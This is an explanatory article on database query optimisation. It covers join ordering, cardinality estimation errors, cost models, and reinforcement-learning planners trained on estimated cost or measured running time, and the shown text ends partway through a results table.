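# Proxy rewards in query optimisation: training on estimated cost or on measured running time

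## How databases choose a query plan and how an agent learns to

Query optimisation is the task of finding a fast way to answer a question, or query, put to a database. A relational database keeps its data in tables, and users write queries mostly in SQL, a language for describing the rows they want without saying how to get them. The query optimiser, or planner, chooses a plan for getting them, which is a tree of operations that read tables and combine their rows, producing the answer at the top. All valid plans for a query return the same result, but one may finish in seconds while another takes hours.

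Since the 1970s, optimisers have compared plans using a cost model, a formula that scores each plan without running it. More recently, researchers have begun to train agents to build plans through reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward for good results. The reward can come from the cost model, which takes almost no time to compute but is often wrong, or from running the plans and timing them, which is closer to what users want but takes much longer.

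### Joins, plans and cardinality

*Learning to Optimize Join Queries With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnan, Yang and colleagues, 2018) uses a small example with three tables to show what the optimiser has to decide. Emp lists each employee's id, name and rank, Pos gives the title and pay code for each rank, and Sal gives the amount for each pay code. To find out what everybody earns, the database has to follow the rank from Emp to Pos and then the pay code from Pos to Sal.

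Each of these steps is a join, which pairs up rows from two tables that match on some column. A join has two inputs, so a query over three tables needs two joins, and the optimiser must choose their order. It can join Emp to Pos and then join the result to Sal, or join Sal to Pos and then join the result to Emp. It could also start with Emp and Sal, but those tables share no column, so the database would have to pair every employee with every salary. Most optimisers leave such plans out of the search.

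The optimiser also chooses a join operator, the algorithm that does the pairing. PostgreSQL's *Planner/Optimizer*, a chapter in the manual of a widely used open-source database, describes three of them:

- A nested loop join scans the right-hand table once for every row of the left-hand table.
- A hash join first loads the right-hand table into a lookup structure, then goes through the left-hand table once and looks up each row.
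- A merge join sorts both tables on the shared column and reads them side by side.

The database must also choose how to read each table. A sequential scan reads the whole table, while an index leads directly to the rows with a given value. *Learned Query Optimizers* (Ding, Zhu and Zhou, 2023) defines a full plan as one that fixes the join order, the join operators and the access paths, which are the ways of reading each table. One plan for the salary query would scan Emp and Pos in full, combine them with a hash join, and then use an index on Sal to look up the amount for each resulting row.

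Which plan is fast depends largely on cardinality, the number of rows that a table, filter or join produces. An example in PostgreSQL's *Using EXPLAIN* joins two tables of 10,000 rows each. When a filter leaves about 10 rows of the first table, the planner picks a nested loop, with an index lookup in the second table for each of those rows. If only the filter is changed, so that it leaves about 100 rows, the planner switches to a hash join, which reads the whole second table.

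### Estimated cost and the search for the cheapest plan

The optimiser does not know these row counts when it chooses a plan, because it would have to run the query to find them. The usual solution dates back to System R, an experimental IBM database that Selinger, Astrahan and colleagues described in 1979. *A Survey on Advancing the DBMS Query Optimizer* (Lan, Bao and Peng, 2021) traces almost all current optimisers to System R or to the later Volcano and Cascades designs, and divides an optimiser's work among a cardinality estimator, a cost model and a search procedure.

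The cardinality estimator predicts row counts from stored statistics. Leis, Gubichev and colleagues (2015) explain in *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?* that PostgreSQL estimates the size of a join by multiplying the row counts of the two inputs, then dividing by the larger of the two join columns' distinct-value counts. If Emp held 10,000 employees and Pos listed 50 ranks, the estimate would be 10,000 × 50 / 50 = 10,000 rows, one per employee. The formula assumes that rows are spread evenly across the values, which is often untrue of real data.

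The cost model turns the predicted row counts into a single number for the plan, the estimated cost. *Access Path Selection in a Relational Database Management System* describes System R's formula, which added the number of disk pages the plan would fetch to a weighted count of the rows it would retrieve from storage. PostgreSQL still uses a similar method. Its manual gives the example of a sequential scan of a table with 345 pages and 10,000 rows. At 1.0 per page and 0.01 per row, the estimated cost is 345 + 100 = 445. Adding a filter raises it to 470, because the processor must also check a condition on every row. A plan's cost is the sum of the costs of its operations. These are expressed relative to reading one page in sequence, which by convention counts as 1, rather than in units of time.

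The optimiser also has to search among possible plans, and their number grows exponentially with the number of joins, as PostgreSQL's *Query Handling as a Complex Optimization Problem* points out. Nine tables allow 518,918,400 different join trees, if swapping a join's left and right inputs counts as a different tree and joins without a shared column are allowed. A choice of three operators at each of the eight joins multiplies that number by 6,561.

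One shortcut is greedy search, which always takes the available join with the lowest cost. Krishnan and colleagues use made-up costs for the salary query to show how this can lead to a worse plan. Greedy search starts by joining Sal to Pos, which costs 90, because joining Emp to Pos costs 100. Adding Emp then costs another 50, for a total of 140. If the plan had started with Emp and Pos, adding Sal would have cost only 10 more, for a total of 110.

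| Join order | First join | Second join | Total estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sal with Pos, then Emp | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Emp with Pos, then Sal | 100 | 10 | 110 |

Greedy search joins Sal and Pos first because 90 is less than 100, and its plan has a total cost of 140. It saves 10 on the first join but adds 40 on the second.

Dynamic programming avoids the trap by working upwards from small sets of tables and recording the cheapest plan for each set. Here it records 100 for Emp and Pos and 90 for Sal and Pos. For all three tables it compares 100 + 10 with 90 + 50 and keeps 110. On three tables this amounts to listing both plans, but on nine tables there are only 511 sets to record, against half a billion trees. The saving is possible because later joins receive the same rows whichever way the database produced them, so a dearer subplan cannot belong to a cheaper whole. (Sort order is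 an exception. A dearer subplan that delivers its rows sorted may save a sort later on, so optimisers keep the cheapest plan for each useful ordering as well.)

A planner that searches in this way, called an exhaustive planner, returns the plan with the lowest estimated cost in its plan space. But the search takes too long for large queries. Finding the best join order is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm stays fast on every query as queries grow, so PostgreSQL switches to a randomised genetic search beyond about a dozen tables.

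### The same task as reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to make a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent observes a state and takes an action, which leads to a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over the whole sequence.

Join ordering fits this description well. The state is the set of partial plans built so far, and an action joins two of them. In the salary query, the agent starts with three separate tables. If it joins Emp to Pos, the new state contains the combined table and Sal. Joining those two completes the plan and ends the episode. An action can also specify the operator, so joining Emp to Pos by a hash join is a different action from joining them by an index lookup.

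*Towards a Hands-Free Query Optimizer through Deep Learning* (Marcus and Papaemmanouil, 2019) describes ReJOIN, an agent that receives a reward of zero after every join except the last, when it receives the reciprocal of the finished plan's estimated cost. In the salary example, that is 1/110, or about 0.0091, for the better order and 1/140, or about 0.0071, for the worse. Krishnan and colleagues instead give a reward after each join, equal to minus that join's cost, so the rewards add up to −110 for the better order and −140 for the worse.

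For a single query the two schemes rank the plans identically. Over many queries they can disagree about which agent is better, because a reciprocal reward differs little between a bad plan and a terrible one. Under ReJOIN's scheme, an agent whose plans always cost 100 would average a reward of 0.01 per query. An agent that produced plans of cost 50 and cost 1,000 equally often would average slightly more, 0.0105, although its average cost is 525.

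To choose well early on, the agent has to know what an action will lead to. The value function V(G) gives the lowest total cost of finishing the plan from state G. Write J(c) for the cost of a join c, and G′ for the state that follows it. The Q-function gives the cost of making that join and then finishing in the best possible way:

Q(G, c) = J(c) + min Q(G′, c′)

The minimum is taken over the joins c′ possible in the new state, and it is zero once the plan is complete. From the starting state, joining Emp to Pos has a Q-value of 100 + 10 = 110, and joining Sal to Pos has a Q-value of 90 + 50 = 140. An agent that takes the action with the lowest Q-value therefore starts by joining Emp to Pos. It chooses as quickly as greedy search and, if its Q-values are right, finds the lowest-cost plan.

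Dynamic programming in effect computes these values exactly and stores them in a table. Krishnan and colleagues replace the table with a neural network that predicts the Q-value from a description of the query and a proposed join. Training uses the recursion. Suppose joining Emp to Pos costs 100 and the network currently predicts 30 for the remaining join. The training target for the first join is then 130. As the network learns from other examples that the remaining join costs 10, the target moves to 110. Networks that predict a query's final cost or running time from a partial plan are called value networks. Unlike a table, one network can serve many queries and make predictions for subplans that were not in its training data, though those predictions may be wrong.

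J in the recursion can come from measured running times instead of the cost model. A database can record how long each operation took, and Krishnan and colleagues also train on such timings. The learning procedure is the same, although the sum over joins is only approximate if parts of the plan run in parallel.

### What the reward stands for

Estimated cost is the output of a formula, so anyone can compute it for thousands of plans without executing one. Measuring running time, which many papers call latency, means waiting for the plan to finish. Suppose the plan with estimated cost 110 takes nine seconds and the plan with estimated cost 140 takes four. An exhaustive planner returns the nine-second plan, and so does an agent that has learned perfectly from estimated cost, although neither has made a mistake in its search. Regret is the running time of the chosen plan minus that of the fastest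 available plan, which is five seconds in this example.

An agent whose reward is running time could learn to prefer the four-second plan, but only after the database has executed plans of both kinds. Thirteen seconds is not long to wait. But an untrained agent picks plans more or less at random, and Marcus and Papaemmanouil found that when they used running time as ReJOIN's reward, its first plans could not finish in any reasonable time. Researchers usually impose a timeout, after which the database stops the plan. This limits the time spent on each plan but leaves the true running time of a stopped plan unknown.

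Estimated cost and running time are both proxy rewards, meaning training signals used in place of the true objective, which is whatever the database's users want from the optimiser. Running time is the closer of the two, but some users also care about memory or other resources. Leis, Gubichev and colleagues (2025) remark in *Still Asking*, a retrospective on their earlier work, that users rarely notice queries that become faster but are quick to report those that slow down. An optimiser that lowers average running time could therefore please users less. The open questions are how much the errors in estimated cost affect an agent trained on it, and when running time is worth the extra effort of measuring it.

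### The Join Order Benchmark

Much of the evidence on that question comes from the Join Order Benchmark (JOB), which Leis and colleagues published in 2015. It consists of 113 test queries over a May 2013 copy of the Internet Movie Database. The copy holds 3.6 GB of data in 21 tables, the largest of which has 36 million rows. The queries contain between 3 and 16 joins, with an average of 8. A typical query retrieves the ratings and release dates of all films by American companies.

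The benchmark uses real data because older benchmarks generate their tables artificially, with the same even spread of values that cardinality estimators assume, which makes estimation look easier than it is. In the film database, actors born in Paris appear in French films more often than they would by chance, and estimators miss such correlations. The 113 queries come from 33 basic structures, each with two to six variants that differ only in their filters. Variants of the same structure can have different best plans, and their running times sometimes differ by orders of magnitude, so an agent cannot do well by memorising one plan per structure.

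One of JOB's authors, then an undergraduate, wrote its queries by hand, and the 2025 retrospective does not claim that they represent real workloads. They contain no grouping, outer joins or subqueries. The retrospective also warns that learned optimisers may overfit to such a small collection, doing well on it for reasons that do not carry over to other queries. Timing plans on JOB's 3.6 GB database is much faster than timing them on a large company's data, which probably makes methods that need many measurements look more practical than they would be at that scale. *JOB-Complex* (Wehrstein, Eckmann and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a harder set of 30 queries, on which traditional and learned cost models led to plans up to 11 times slower than the best ones.

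## Why estimated cost and running time disagree

PostgreSQL computes an estimated cost by multiplying amounts of work by prices. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Performance Tuning with Optimal Exploration of Optimizer Cost Model Parameter Space*, write the cost of a plan P as

cost(P) = n_s·c_s + n_r·c_r + n_t·c_t + n_i·c_i + n_o·c_o

Each n is an amount of work: pages read in sequence, pages read in random order, rows processed, index entries processed, and basic operations such as checking a condition. Each c is the weight given to one unit of that work, by default 1, 4, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.0025 respectively. In the filtered scan with an estimated cost of 470, for example, checking 10,000 conditions at 0.0025 each adds 25.

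The optimiser calculates the amounts of work in a plan from estimated row counts, so errors in those counts make the amounts wrong. Even if the amounts are right, estimated cost can disagree with running time because the cost formula's weights for each kind of work don't suit the machine, or because running time depends on something the formula leaves out.

### Wrong row counts

Optimisers mostly keep statistics on each column separately. To estimate how many rows meet two conditions, they multiply the fractions of rows that meet each one, which is right only if the conditions are independent. Leis and colleagues, in their 2025 retrospective, give the example of a search for cars with make Honda and model Accord. Every Accord is a Honda, so the condition on the make removes no further rows. Suppose a table lists a million cars, of which 10% are Hondas and 1% are Accords. The optimiser estimates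 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1,000 rows, but there are 10,000.

The error can grow with each join, because the estimate for a join starts from the estimates for its inputs. Suppose a second table lists repairs, two per car on average, and the query selects only repairs that used Honda parts, which are 10% of all repairs. The optimiser estimates 1,000 × 2 × 0.1 = 200 rows. If every repair to an Accord uses Honda parts, the true number is 20,000. Suppose a third table lists the workshops, and the 10% of them that are Honda dealers carry out half of the Accord repairs. If the query is also restricted to Honda dealers, the optimiser estimates 20 rows, but the true number is 10,000.

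| Rows after each step | Estimated | True | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accords | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Their repairs with Honda parts | 200 | 20,000 | 100 |
| Those repairs at Honda dealers | 20 | 10,000 | 500 |

If the next join is a nested loop, the optimiser has estimated the cost of 20 scans of the right-hand table, but the database will carry out 10,000. A hash join would scan that table only once.

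Leis and colleagues measured such errors in 2015 on the Join Order Benchmark. They collected size estimates from five systems (PostgreSQL, the in-memory database HyPer and three unnamed commercial products) for every intermediate result the queries could produce, and ran counting queries to find the true sizes. For filters on a single table, the typical estimate was almost exactly right in all five systems. In PostgreSQL, 90% of these estimates were within a factor of 2.08 of the true size, but the worst was off by a factor of 207. Estimates for joins were much worse. The table gives the share of join estimates that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, for PostgreSQL and for the commercial system with the best estimator.

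| Number of joins | PostgreSQL | Best commercial system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 15% |
| 2 | 32% | 25% |
| 3 | 52% | 36% |

Errors by a factor of 1,000 were routine in all five systems, and none could detect correlations between columns in different tables. PostgreSQL's estimates could also change with the order in which a query's text listed the tables and conditions. For one query with two joins and a true result of 2,600 rows, changing that order alone produced estimates of 3, 9, 128 or 310 rows.

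More accurate statistics did not reliably improve the estimates. PostgreSQL's formula for join size divides by a number of distinct values, which it estimates from a sample and often underestimates for large tables. When Leis and colleagues supplied the exact numbers, the errors varied slightly less, but the join-size estimates fell even further below the true sizes. Dividing by too small a number had made the estimates larger, which partly offset the error from assuming independence.

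Most of the errors in the 2015 measurements were underestimates. Ten years later, the same researchers reported that optimisers tend to overestimate as joins are added on SQLStorm, a newer benchmark with queries written by language models. Errors therefore generally seem to grow with the number of joins, but whether they are underestimates or overestimates depends on the data and the queries. Lee, Dutt and colleagues (2023) reached a similar view in *Analyzing the Impact of Cardinality Estimation on Execution Plans*, which studied customers' databases in Microsoft SQL Server. The most common cause of harmful errors there was skew, where a few values in a join column account for many of its rows. Skew leads to an underestimate if the filters keep the frequent values and an overestimate if they remove them.

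### Wrong prices and missing terms

PostgreSQL's developers set the default cost constants without knowing what machine a database would run on. The constants also reflect little of that machine's current state. A sequential scan of 345 pages adds 345 to the estimated cost whether the pages are on disk or already in memory, although reading from memory is far faster. Lan and colleagues point out that an operation's true cost also depends on what other queries are running, and that cost models become much more complicated in parallel and distributed databases.

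A hash join also slows down if its lookup table outgrows the memory allowed for it, because the database has to write part of the table to disk. With parallel execution, the amount of work no longer determines how long a query takes. For one test query, Wu, Wang and colleagues found that plans built around the same index scan took about 19 seconds without parallelism and about 14 seconds with two processes.

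One remedy is to measure the cost parameters. Wu, Chi, Zhu and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting query execution time*, did this for PostgreSQL using simple queries whose row counts they knew. To find the time for one basic operation, for example, they timed a query that reads a table held in memory and another that also counts its rows, then divided the extra time by the number of rows. They did this on two computers, one with a single core and 2 GB of memory and the other with eight cores and 16 GB. The measured parameters, relative to reading one page in sequence, were as follows.

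| Unit of work | PostgreSQL's default | Smaller computer | Larger computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page read in random order | 4 | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| Row processed | 0.01 | 0.0030 | 0.0028 |
| Index entry processed | 0.005 | 0.0006 | 0.0007 |
| Basic operation | 0.0025 | 0.0020 | 0.0014 |

The default price for a random read was more than three times too high for one computer and less than half of what it should have been for the other. (Random reads were also the hardest to price, because real queries seldom read pages in a purely random order.)

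With the measured cost units, the formula predicted running times in milliseconds well as long as the row counts were right. PostgreSQL's row estimates worked almost as well as the true counts on artificial data with evenly spread values, but the predictions were worse on skewed data. Wu, Chi and colleagues recovered much of the accuracy by first running the chosen plan on a sample of the data and using the row counts from the sample.

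That correction is practical for a single plan, but it takes too long to repeat for every plan in a search. On a 1 GB database, processing a sample large enough for good predictions took about 20% as long as running the query, so sampling for five candidate plans would take about as long as the query. The relative overhead fell below 4% on a 10 GB database, but optimisers compare thousands of plans, so they still rely on quick estimates from stored statistics.

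Leis and colleagues separated the two kinds of error more directly. They modified PostgreSQL to replace its estimated row counts with the true ones, then compared the estimated cost of each query's plan with the query's running time. With PostgreSQL's own row counts, cost and running time were only loosely correlated. With the true row counts, cost became a reliable predictor, and a straight line fitted to the data predicted running times with a median error of 38%.

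They then tried to improve the cost formula. By default, PostgreSQL weights reading a page 400 times as heavily as a basic operation on a row, which made little sense in their experiment because the whole database fitted in memory. Multiplying the processor weights by 50 cut the median error to 30%. When the optimiser was given true row counts, the plans it chose with the new weights ran 41% faster on average than those it chose with the default weights.

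A far simpler formula, which ignores the disk and counts only rows, did nearly as well. Scanning a table costs 0.2 per row, a hash join adds 1 for each row it produces, and an index lookup costs 2. A hash join of 10,000 employees with 50 ranks therefore costs 0.2 × 10,000 + 0.2 × 50 + 10,000 = 12,010. Given true row counts, this formula led to plans that ran 34% faster than those from PostgreSQL's standard cost model, which has more than 4,000 lines of code. The formula did well partly because the database fit in memory, where leaving out disk reads matters less.

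### From wrong estimates to slow plans

A wrong estimate does harm only if it changes the optimiser's choice of plan. To find out how often wrong estimates do harm, Leis and colleagues ran each benchmark query twice, once with the plan PostgreSQL chose from its estimated row counts and once with the plan it chose from the true ones. About 36% of the queries took at least twice as long with estimated row counts, and about 11% took at least ten times as long. Some did not finish in a reasonable time. For most of the rest, the difference was small.

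Two features of PostgreSQL 9.4 caused most of the slowdowns. The optimiser chose nested loops without an index because it had estimated very few rows, and turning these joins off let every query finish. Hash joins fixed the size of their lookup tables according to the estimate, so an underestimate produced a table that was too small and slow to search. Once the researchers had also let the tables grow as needed, fewer than 4% of the queries took more than twice as long as they did with true row counts, even though the estimates were no better.

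This held only while the database had few indexes. When Leis and colleagues added an index to every column that refers to another table, the share of queries slowed by a factor of two or more rose to 40%. Without those indexes, most plans have to scan the large tables in full, which limits the differences between plans. The added indexes let a good plan avoid these scans, but the optimiser needs accurate row counts to find it. Queries ran faster overall with the added indexes, even though PostgreSQL fell further short of the best available plan.

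Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment in SQL Server on a much wider range of queries, including some from six real databases. They computed the exact row count for every part of each query where the optimiser needed one, and compared the resulting plan with the original. They left out queries for which they could not obtain all the counts, which may have excluded some of the hardest cases.

With conventional storage and indexes, exact row counts changed the speed of 70% of the queries by less than 20%. They made 13% at least twice as fast and 5% at least ten times as fast. The Join Order Benchmark was unusually sensitive, with about 30% of its queries becoming at least twice as fast. No query on the catalogue of a source control system improved that much. Those queries had several strict filters that left fewer than ten rows, and SQL Server had already estimated those well.

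The benefit of exact row counts also depended on how the database stored its tables. When the researchers switched to column storage, which keeps each column separately and does not support index lookups, only about 5% of the Join Order Benchmark queries became at least twice as fast with exact row counts. The figure across all the workloads was still 13%, so the benefit had moved to other queries.

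Most of these tests ran with SQL Server's safeguards turned off. One safeguard is bitmap filtering, in which a hash join uses the rows of one input to discard non-matching rows of the other early. With column storage, bitmap filtering alone made 36% of the queries at least twice as fast, and adding exact row counts raised this only to 42%. Another safeguard is the adaptive join, which chooses between a hash join and a nested loop after the database has counted the rows of the first input. It helped far less, making fewer than 1% of queries twice as fast on its own, compared with 14% when combined with exact row counts. An adaptive join can change the operator but not the join order, and it happens too late to undo earlier steps.

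Correcting every estimate is probably unnecessary. For queries that had more than 100 parts and had improved at least twofold, Lee and colleagues found that exact counts for 1% to 5% of the parts produced the same plan as exact counts for all of them. But they identified these parts only after they had all the counts.

Correcting some estimation errors can take more time than it saves. *SWatcher+* (Liu, Capol and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a learned cardinality estimator up to date as the data changes. An early version tracked the true row counts of filters on single tables and retrained the estimator when its errors grew too large. In one test, this added 116 seconds of work and saved 66 seconds of query execution. Liu and colleagues also found that correcting the estimates for filters but not for joins sometimes led to worse plans, presumably because it removed errors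 that had been offsetting others.

### Whether learned cost models choose better plans

A learned cost model replaces the formula with a model trained on past executions to predict a plan's running time from a description of the plan. In principle this can deal with both kinds of error, because the model can learn how fast the machine is and which combinations of tables and filters take longer than expected from their estimated row counts.

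The accuracy of early learned models depended heavily on their training queries. Wu, Chi and colleagues compared their calibrated formula with several learned models on types of query absent from the training data. One model had an average error of 3% on one type of query and 1,216% on another. The calibrated formula was competitive with the learned models and often better, and it needed less than an hour of measurements.

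Later models predict more accurately, but that has not always led to better plans. *How Good are Learned Cost Models, Really?* (Heinrich, Luthra and colleagues, 2025) tested seven recent learned cost models on the choices an optimiser has to make and found that a traditional cost model often still did better.

*JOB-Complex*, which shares some authors with that comparison, reports a similar pattern for a learned model called Zero-Shot. On JOB-light, a simplified version of the Join Order Benchmark, Zero-Shot's plans took 1.12 times as long as the best possible ones, against 1.18 for PostgreSQL. On the full benchmark, PostgreSQL did better, at 1.99 against 2.39 for Zero-Shot.

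A likely reason is that the two tasks involve different plans. Databases mostly execute plans that an optimiser has already judged to be good, so a model trained on past executions learns from few bad ones. When it chooses among all the candidate plans for a query, many are unlike any it was trained on, and wrongly predicting that just one bad plan is fast can lead it to choose that plan.

Learned cardinality estimators, which predict only row counts and leave the cost formula unchanged, have a somewhat better record. Leis and colleagues note in 2025 that several independent studies found them more accurate than traditional estimators on benchmarks such as JOB. They are still not widely used. They take a lot of computation to train and run, adapt poorly when the data changes, and make errors that are hard to predict.

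### Which error matters more

For queries with many joins over correlated data, wrong row counts matter more than errors in the cost formula. They can change the estimated cost by factors of thousands, whereas PostgreSQL's formula had a median error of 38% in the 2015 experiment once the row counts were right. Guy Lohman, who spent much of his career on query optimisation at IBM, wrote in 2014 that in his experience the cost model adds an error of at most 30%. That limit seems too low, since half of the queries in the 2015 experiment exceeded 38%, but wrong row counts can clearly cause much larger errors. The 2025 retrospective keeps this conclusion. Its main correction to the original paper is to the comparison of search methods, where a data-handling mistake had made some results wrong.

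The cost formula matters more as the row counts become more accurate. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, exact row counts made 1% of queries at least twice as slow with conventional storage, and 3% with column storage. The usual cause was that the weights in SQL Server's cost formula suited older disks, on which random reads are much slower than sequential ones. The test machines had solid-state drives, where the gap is smaller, so the optimiser avoided index lookups that would have been faster than scans. In TPC-DS, a standard industry benchmark, 3% of the queries slowed down so much that they cancelled out the time saved on the 19% that improved.

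Wrong cost parameters may also slow queries more when data has to come from disk. Wu, Wang and colleagues kept PostgreSQL's row counts fixed and varied only its cost parameters, from a tenth to ten times the default. They ran the resulting plans and chose the fastest for each query, which cut the total time for the Join Order Benchmark from 138.75 to 73.08 minutes. Each run started with nothing in memory and the data on hard disks. Under the default parameters, a few queries in another benchmark took more than 20 minutes because their plans relied on index lookups, each of which required a random read from disk.

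Changing a cost parameter can make up for a wrong row count, so wrong parameters did not necessarily cause half of the original running time. If the optimiser expects only a tenth of the random reads that a plan will make, multiplying the cost parameter for random reads by ten gives the right total cost for them. The best value of this parameter varied widely from query to query, although the disks stayed the same. At least part of the gain therefore probably came from offsetting errors in the row counts, and no single set of parameters would have achieved all of it.

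## What an estimated cost must get right to pick a fast plan

Wrong estimates do harm only when they change which plan the optimiser picks, so a small error can matter more than a large one. A cost model's accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how fast the chosen plans will run.

### Four kinds of agreement

Estimated cost can agree with running time in four ways:

- Equal values: every plan's cost is its running time in seconds.
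- Correlation: cost and running time rise together, roughly along a straight line. The correlation coefficient is 1 for a perfect rising line, 0 for no linear relation and −1 for a perfect falling line.
- The same order: of any two plans, the one with the lower cost is also the faster.
- The same minimum: the plan with the lowest cost is the fastest plan.

If every plan's estimated cost equals its running time, the two measures are also highly correlated, rank the plans in the same order and have the same minimum. Ranking the plans in the same order is enough to guarantee the same minimum. A high correlation guarantees neither the same order nor the same minimum unless it is perfect.

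The table shows four plans for one query and the costs that three imaginary cost models give them. Regret here is the extra running time compared with plan A.

| | Running time | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 2 s | 210 | 10 | 200 |
| Plan B | 3 s | 200 | 900 | 300 |
| Plan C | 60 s | 6,000 | 50 | 6,000 |
| Plan D | 70 s | 7,000 | 40 | 190 |
| Correlation with running time | | 0.9999 | −0.53 | 0.47 |
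| Pairs in the right order | | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Plan chosen | | B | A | D |
| Regret | | 1 s | 0 s | 68 s |

Model X's costs correlate almost perfectly with running time, but they put plans A and B in the wrong order, so the planner picks a plan that takes a second longer than the fastest. Under model Y, slower plans tend to have lower costs, yet the planner picks the fastest plan. Model Z puts as many pairs of plans in the right order as model Y, and its costs correlate much better with running time. But it gives the slowest plan a slightly lower cost than the fastest, so the planner picks the slowest, which takes 68 seconds longer.

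Only the same minimum is needed for zero regret. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BASE*, state this as a lemma about reinforcement learning. Let C(s) be the estimated cost of a complete plan s and L(s) its running time. A reward based on cost and a reward based on running time lead to the same optimal policy if, for every query,

argmin C(s) = argmin L(s)

where argmin means the plan or plans with the lowest value, among all complete plans for that query. The condition covers ties too: if several plans share the lowest cost, all of them must be equally fast.

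The lemma is about optimal policies, so it guarantees little when a search misses the lowest-cost plan. Under model Y, A has the lowest cost and D the second-lowest, so a planner that misses A and picks D needs 70 seconds. Under model X, A has the second-lowest cost. An agent that usually finds low-cost plans but seldom the lowest-cost one would probably do better with model X.

Real cost models do not meet the condition for every query. Chen and colleagues trained a value network on PostgreSQL's estimated costs and again on costs they corrected with measurements. For one query in the Join Order Benchmark, the plan from the corrected costs had 17 times the estimated cost of the other plan but ran 3.6 times as fast.

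Such cases may be uncommon. Chen and colleagues trained one network on cost and another on running time until both converged, and fewer than 5% of the cost-trained network's plans were long-running compared with the other network's. But the network trained on running time did not necessarily find the fastest plans available, so choosing plans by cost may have missed the fastest one more often than that.

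### How accurate the row counts must be

Most large errors in estimated cost come from wrong estimates of row counts. Researchers usually measure the accuracy of these estimates by the q-error, which is the true count divided by the estimate or the estimate divided by the true count, whichever is larger. An estimate of 20 rows when there are 10,000 has a q-error of 500, and so does an estimate of 10,000 when there are 20.

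In *Preventing bad plans by bounding the impact of cardinality estimation errors* (2009), Moerkotte, Neumann and Steidl proved that the optimiser picks the optimal plan if the q-error stays below a certain threshold. They also proved that if the q-error never exceeds some number q, the chosen plan costs at most q⁴ times as much as the optimal one.

Such a bound can be derived in a simpler case, where a plan's cost is the sum of the row counts its joins produce. If every row-count estimate is within a factor of q of the true count, every plan's estimated cost is within a factor of q of its true cost. At worst, the optimiser underestimates the chosen plan's cost by a factor of q and overestimates the optimal plan's by the same factor, so the chosen plan's true cost can be up to q² times the optimal plan's. Some cost formulas multiply two row counts, for example when a nested loop compares every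 row of one table with every row of another. Each cost can then be wrong by a factor of q², and the same argument gives a bound of q⁴.

The bound holds only if the q-error stays below q for all the intermediate results in the plans being compared, because a single bad estimate can give a terrible plan a low estimated cost. It limits the cost that the formula gives for the true row counts, so it carries over to running time only as far as the formula is right. The bound also grows very quickly with q. A q-error of 2 allows a plan with 16 times the cost of the best one, and a q-error of 10 allows one with 10,000 times the cost. Leis and colleagues found that PostgreSQL's estimates were off by a factor of 10 or more for about half of the three-join results they measured.

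Mandarapu and Kunkunuru show in *When Does q-error Predict Plan Regret?* (2026) that the threshold below which errors do no harm depends on how close the competing plans are in cost. They again take cost to be the sum of row counts. Suppose the intermediate results that only the best plan uses total 100 rows, and those that only its rival uses total 400. If the optimiser overestimates the first total by a factor of 2 and underestimates the second by the same factor, both estimates are 200 and the plans tie. A q-error below 2 therefore cannot change the choice. In general, the threshold is the square root of the ratio between the two totals.

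When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru added small random errors to the true counts, this threshold was a good predictor of which queries would get worse plans. The rank correlation, which compares two orderings on the same scale from −1 to 1, was 0.70 on one benchmark and 0.79 on another. (They measured regret as a ratio of costs rather than as a difference in seconds.)

Four learned estimators made much larger errors, and with these a query's q-error was almost useless as a predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.05. A better predictor, with a correlation of 0.54, was the average cost of the plans the optimiser would choose if its estimates were close to random, relative to the cost of the best plan. When the researchers ran the plans in PostgreSQL and used measured running times, the correlation was −0.16 for the q-error and 0.42 for the average over near-random choices.

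When estimates are poor, the likely slowdown depends heavily on how much the available plans differ in running time. If all of a query's plans take about three seconds, choosing the wrong one adds little time, however wrong the row counts are. Knowing how much the running times differ helps to find the queries at risk, but not to choose between two estimators for the same query.

### Training estimators for better plans

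*Flow-Loss* (Negi, Marcus and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which reducing an error leads to a worse plan. A query joins table A to tables B and C, and the optimiser must choose which join to do first. A plan's cost is the sum of all row counts except that of the final result, which is the same for both plans. Tables A, B and C have 4, 2 and 2 rows, so they add 8 to each plan's cost.

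| | True | Estimator 1 | Estimator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows from joining A and B | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Rows from joining A and C | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Cost of starting with A and B | 13 | 18 | 18 |
| Cost of starting with A and C | 16 | 24 | 16 |

Estimator 1 puts both join sizes at twice their true values, and the optimiser still picks the right plan. Estimator 2 gets one join size exactly right but still overestimates the other, so the optimiser picks the wrong plan.

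Training an estimator on the q-error rewards both corrections equally. Negi and colleagues wanted a training signal that depends on the resulting plan instead. The cost of the chosen plan, recalculated with the true row counts, is such a signal, but it gives a neural network no direction in which to improve. Neural networks learn from small adjustments, and a small change in an estimate usually leaves the chosen plan the same.

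Flow-Loss replaces the all-or-nothing choice with a gradual one. It treats the possible plans as paths through an electrical circuit in which each join is a resistor and its estimated cost is the resistance. One unit of current flows from the start to the finished query. Most of it takes the cheaper paths, but some flows along every path, so a change in any estimate shifts the current a little. The loss is the sum over all joins of

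(true cost of the join) × (current through it)²

which is lowest when the estimates divide the current as the true costs would.

A rough calculation treats the two plans in the example as separate wires. With true costs of 13 and 16, the cheaper plan carries 55% of the current and the loss is 7.17. Estimator 1 sends 57% through that plan, for a loss of 7.18, while estimator 2 sends only 47%, for a loss of 7.36. Flow-Loss is therefore lower for estimator 1, despite its larger errors. An estimator trained with Flow-Loss might make every row count about five times too large, because that seldom changes which plan is cheapest.

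Negi and colleagues tested the method on more than 13,000 queries generated from 15 templates over the film database behind the Join Order Benchmark. The table gives results for one of their two network designs on new queries from the same templates. Plan cost is PostgreSQL's cost for the chosen plan, calculated with the true row counts.

| Source of row counts | Median q-error | 99th percentile of q-error | Mean plan cost (millions) | Mean running time |
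|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 43 | 2,200,000 | 10.7 | 20.9 s |
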